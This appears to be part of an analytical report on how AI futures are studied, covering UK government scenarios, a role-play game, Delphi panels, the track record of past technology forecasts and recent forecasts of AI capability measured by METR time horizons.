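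The "Wild West" has the closest scores, but its description doesn't fit well, because three American companies make the strongest models. GO-Science was right to expect a few large companies to dominate for several years. However, it gave access either the lowest or the highest score in every scenario, and actual access is in between. Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run, and the best of these are only some months behind the leaders, so a few companies control the newest abilities only briefly. A minister who tested a policy against all five scenarios would have missed this situation.

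GO-Science suggests three uses for the scenarios. A department can choose the future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which is called backcasting. It can stress-test a policy by asking how it would perform in each scenario. A plan to inspect the largest AI companies, for instance, might work in the Knife's Edge scenario, where few people control the systems, but fail in the Wild West scenario. A department can also check its plans against sudden shocks.

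To allow for such tests, GO-Science kept new UK government policies out of the scenarios and avoided any future that was mostly pleasant. This makes sense for stress-testing, but it leaves little room for Dator's disciplined society, in which a government might restrict AI on purpose. In the public consultation, people who discussed the five scenarios said safety mattered most and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. Having just considered five troubled futures may have influenced their responses, though they may well hold these views anyway.

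### Playing out a race

In the role-play game *Intelligence Rising*, people play the governments and companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. Their choices can change how events unfold, which isn't possible in a written scenario. Avin argued in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) that realistic role-play was a neglected way to study AI, before helping to create the game.

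Four teams play, usually two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research effort and chooses up to two other actions, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's model. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber strength. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but some outcomes count as a loss for everyone.

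Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Spying was common, and companies usually sided with their own governments. Companies often stressed safety to officials while giving it low priority in private. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time. In some games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, and even then players found it hard to trust one another.

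These patterns are not a sound basis for probabilities. The designers built a race into the game, so the teams' racing is weak evidence of what would happen in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and later wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and none in mainland China, though some were online. China's leaders tended to be more consistent than America's in the games, but this may reflect how mostly Western players imagine them.

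Repeated games are better at finding weaknesses in a plan. If players keep finding ways to cheat on an agreement, that is useful to a diplomat even if the real countries would behave differently. The players also learn how it feels to make such decisions with too little time and information, which was the game's main purpose.

### Vivid stories and false agreement

Detail makes a scenario useful but can also make it seem more likely than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average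 estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the whole story more believable.

AI scenarios give many reasons for the events they describe. A story in which a company automates its research, a rival steals the model and a government seizes both may be easier to believe than the claim alone that a government will take over an AI company, but it is less probable because the other events must happen too.

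Delphi panels have a different weakness, which is that their members can converge without becoming more accurate. One of Dalkey and Helmer's first panels estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The seven experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the later answers were more accurate, because no such attack took place. People may move towards the group because they have read a good argument, or only because they don't want to stand out. In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported that they had told a panel it had rated an item highly when it had actually rated it low. In the next round, the panel rated the item well above average.

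The choice of participants affects a panel's results. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and that such people may be unusually worried. Forecasters with good records often give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts judged ordinary users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but the researchers did not ask those groups what they feared. Ojanen and colleagues had only two people from industry in their first round and one in their second.

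The questions also limit which changes can count as important. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems themselves among the 24 risks, but their scale measured only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Several experts didn't know how to rate this risk, so the researchers left it out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings did not mean it was unimportant.

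Scenario writers usually answer many of these criticisms by saying that they aren't trying to predict anything. GO-Science says this directly about its five scenarios and expects the real future to contain elements of all of them. A scenario that exposes a weak plan is useful even if it never comes true.

The reply is a good answer to people who grade scenarios as forecasts. A ministry still needs probabilities, but it can wait to estimate them until it knows which futures would change its decision. If its large retraining scheme fails only when few jobs disappear, it can ask forecasters whether the chance of mass job losses is above or below 62.5 per cent. They may agree on that even if they can't agree on an exact probability.

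## How accurate past forecasts of technological impact have been

People have rarely predicted the social effects of technology, such as job losses, correctly. In 1938, American radio experts expected a machine in the home to receive the newspaper by radio every morning. danwang.co's *Technological predictions* quotes a report that only "certain technical details" stood in the way. Many people now read the news on a machine at home, so the experts were right that such a device would exist, but they expected it to become common about sixty years too early. They also seem to have expected the newspaper itself to stay the same, but the internet took away much of the advertising that paid for newspapers.

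Forecasts can fail separately on whether a technology will exist, when it will arrive and what impact it will have, and impact seems to be the hardest to predict. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts in a field did no better than anyone else.

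One reason is that a technology's effects depend on its price, the law and whether people want it, as well as on whether it works. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) points out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them. Wise compared groups of predictions, so the study doesn't show whether the people who were right about a device were also right about its effects. But it gives a ministry little reason to trust someone's views on AI and wages just because that person predicted chatbots.

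### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges with scientific backgrounds to rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable and came true) to 5 (absurd). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

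*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication passed, well ahead of every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

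Nearly all the forecasts Albright scored predicted only that something would exist. Two readers in 1967 could have agreed that businesses would use computers everywhere, while one expected computers to put most office workers out of a job and the other expected them to make hardly any difference to productivity. Albright's scores can't show which reader's expectation was more accurate.

The scoring could also count a forecast as accurate when half the judges thought it hadn't happened. This would occur if four judges gave it 1 and the other four gave it 3, meaning "not yet". Vague wording made such splits more likely. The judges disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", a phrase that could cover many different things.

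Nobody knows whether 45 per cent is a good result, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected. Kahn and Wiener do look overconfident, however. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser noticed that they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply a chance of up to 83 per cent for each. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

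### A thousand checked forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate overall, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later.

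The research grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project's extended dataset. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and were able to check 1,055 against later evidence. About half of the assessable forecasts were left unchecked. The checked forecasts could look more accurate than the full set, because there may be no document recording that a predicted machine never appeared.

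Dropping vague forecasts also removes many claims about society, because "robots will do a defined job by 1995" is much easier to check than "robots will transform family life". The results therefore apply mostly to forecasts of whether and when a technology would appear.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in studies of past forecasts and found it difficult to learn much of value. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have over a million people by 2000, but city boundaries are unclear, and the available sources didn't give figures for that year. Forecasters also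 rarely said how confident they were, and hardly anyone planned to check the results.

Modern forecasting platforms avoid most of these problems by writing precise questions and recording probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million settled questions from four platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some highly consequential areas. This is encouraging, but the questions covered periods of hours to years, and the effects of a technology can take decades to appear.

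### Nuclear power and the internet

Civil nuclear power is a classic example of a technology whose impact was overestimated. In a 1954 speech, Lewis Strauss predicted that his generation's children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", know of great famines only as history, and live far longer than their parents. The British government's 1955 White Paper, *A Programme of Nuclear Power*, was more cautious. It planned twelve stations with up to 2,000 megawatts of capacity by about 1965, producing electricity at roughly the cost of coal power. Britain passed 2,000 megawatts on time, but the electricity cost more than coal power, and most of the hoped-for effects depended on the economics.

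Later forecasters extended the early growth much too far. Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 forecast that "installed power" in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is far too small for all power stations, so the forecast almost certainly covers only nuclear ones. The six countries that belonged to the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, about a quarter of the prediction.

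Some early forecasts underestimated the internet's impact. Lawrence Roberts, who led the design of its predecessor, the ARPANET, wrote in 1967 that sending messages between people was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". By 1973, email made up about three-quarters of the network's traffic. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that people did not consider the internet inherently disruptive when it was introduced, and that it took almost three decades to open for commercial use. That account is slightly too simple, because in 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both funded computer research at the Pentagon, predicted that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face. They expected this too soon, but they foresaw more of the impact than Roberts did.

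The table gives a rough judgement of how some of today's criteria would have rated the two technologies at the time.

| Criterion | Nuclear power in 1955 | ARPANET in 1973 | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many uses | Mainly electricity and ships | Any kind of message or data | Yes |
| Continued improvement | Promised, with no record of costs | Computing was getting cheaper fast | Yes |
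| Complementary invention | Fed power into the existing grid | Users had already added email | Yes |
| Practically irreversible change | None yet in civilian life | None yet | No |
| Strength of public feeling | High | Almost none | No, it pointed the wrong way |
| Faster economic growth | None yet | None yet | No |
| Speed of spread | Governments planning dozens of stations | About 40 sites after four years | No, it pointed the wrong way |

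The three tests for a general-purpose technology perform best, but such a table is easy to fill in with hindsight. An enthusiast in 1955 would have added nuclear aircraft, desalination and canal-digging to the list of uses, and assumed that costs would fall as engineers gained experience. The most useful evidence was that ARPANET's users were already doing something important that its designers hadn't planned, while the equivalent uses of nuclear power were mostly proposals.

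Nuclear reactors and the internet would both have passed a looser checklist. The National Research Council suggests asking whether a technology does any of ten things, such as delivering a capability at a previously unavailable level or combining with other technologies. A reactor clearly does at least one of these. Another item on the list is whether the technology has become mainstream, which nobody could have used to pick out the internet in 1973.

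### Why passing a checklist proves so little

A checklist can pass most transformative technologies even when most of the technologies it passes are not transformative. For example, if 5 per cent of 1,000 promising technologies will prove transformative, a checklist that passes 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest will pass 40 transformative technologies and 190 others.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
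|---|---|---|---|
| Prove transformative | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 technologies that pass the checklist, 40 are transformative, or about 17 per cent. That is more than triple the odds without the checklist, but a government that backed all 230 would still be wrong about 190 of them.

This is hard to see in hindsight. A historian who tests the checklist on steam, electricity and the internet sees only the top row and concludes that it works 80 per cent of the time. The 190 failures in the second row include technologies like nuclear aircraft, which few people study. The same selection distorts forecasters' reputations. Kiplinger's *Our Greatest Tech Forecasts of the Last 90 Years* includes a 1993 prediction of cable television with up to 500 channels. A newsletter that has made predictions every week for 90 years was bound to get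 some right, and a list of its best doesn't show how many it got wrong.

A second checklist of the same quality would raise the chance to 46 per cent if its errors were independent of the first's. The errors in today's criteria aren't independent, because a technology with many uses usually scores well on generality, breadth and range at once.

For AI, 5 per cent is probably too low a starting point, because more than a billion people already use it, which is true of very few promising technologies. With a starting point of 30 per cent, passing the same checklist would raise the chance to about 63 per cent. The result depends at least as much on the starting figure as on the checklist, and nobody has a good way to choose that figure.

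### How forecasters did on AI milestones

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, four of which concerned AI milestones. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

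| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, especially the superforecasters. But there were only four questions, and the same improvement in language models helped with all of them, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to get all four wrong.

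The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected about half that, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore did not consistently underestimate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views of the long-term risks.

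Some well-informed people have also expected too much of AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. By August, progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, well short of what those arguments suggested. More prominent predictions have done worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five public forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and only the one about Olympiad gold had succeeded. The site picks the most prominent claims, so these five aren't a fair sample of AI forecasting.

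In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton overestimated AI's impact on radiology. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists.

### The 2026 panel and METR's measurements

METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. A model with an 80 per cent horizon of three hours should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among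 the public.

The experts' answer implies a doubling roughly every seven months, almost exactly the historical rate that Greenblatt gives. The experts seem to have extended the old trend, although progress had already sped up. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

METR published new results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give a success rate. If it is 50 per cent, as in METR's best-known figures, the one-week figure can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts.

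If the 80 per cent horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after May, it would have reached nearly 11 hours by 20 November, about three times what the panel expected for the end of the year. It would also have passed the eight-hour mark, which the median expert had given an even chance of being reached by 2030. This is a rough estimate, and it could be too high if the May model was unusually far ahead of the trend.

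The measurements are also less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were three hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours.

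When tasks are measured by how long they take people, equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend was extending one in which successive tenfold increases had been getting harder.

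### Surprising ability, unknown impact

METR's older tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and success that is harder to define. AI still does much worse on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before.

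Companies' own records show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a ten-hour horizon on benchmarks would correspond to about 18 minutes in internal work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

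Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, but that doesn't show that they underestimated its effect on society. Two forecasters might both give a 6 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy by 2035. One thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will become capable enough, and a 30 per cent chance of transformation if it does. The other puts those figures at 60 and 10 per cent. If AI becomes capable enough, the first should raise the forecast to 30 per cent and the second only to 10. Anyone who wants to correct these forecasts for AI's surprising progress has to know why each forecaster was doubtful.

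The tournament asked about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. Those questions resolve in 2030 and will provide some direct evidence of forecasters' accuracy.

### Predictions that attract money

Technology forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict, though accuracy studies usually assume they don't. New Space Economy notes that companies publish market forecasts to help raise money, and that governments publish roadmaps to align budgets and industry. If investors believe that AI will transform the economy, they pay for chips and researchers, the models improve, and the forecast looks more accurate. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy, describes how success attracts investment and talent, which bring more success, so that a small error in an early forecast can become a large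 one.

Moore's Law is the usual example of a forecast that came true partly because people acted on it. Gordon Moore made it in 1965 as both an observation and a forecast. Chip companies later planned their research around it and spent billions of dollars keeping up, because any firm that fell behind the expected pace would lose customers.

Investment doesn't always make a forecast come true. Governments that believed the 1950s forecasts about nuclear power paid for reactors and got them, but they couldn't make the electricity cheap. Investors in AI are likely to have more influence over what models can do than over how models change society. They can pay for another data centre, but they can't make courts accept an AI's evidence or patients trust its diagnosis. Forecasts of capability should therefore be the most self-fulfilling, which is another reason not to treat their success as support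 for forecasts of impact.

A good forecast can also look wrong because it influenced events. Vanston, who chaired a forecasting firm, argued that the best forecasts often don't come true because people act to prevent the predicted outcome. If economists warn of mass unemployment among office workers and governments respond by retraining workers and slowing adoption, unemployment may hardly rise, and a reviewer rating the forecast on a five-point scale in 2050 would probably mark it down.
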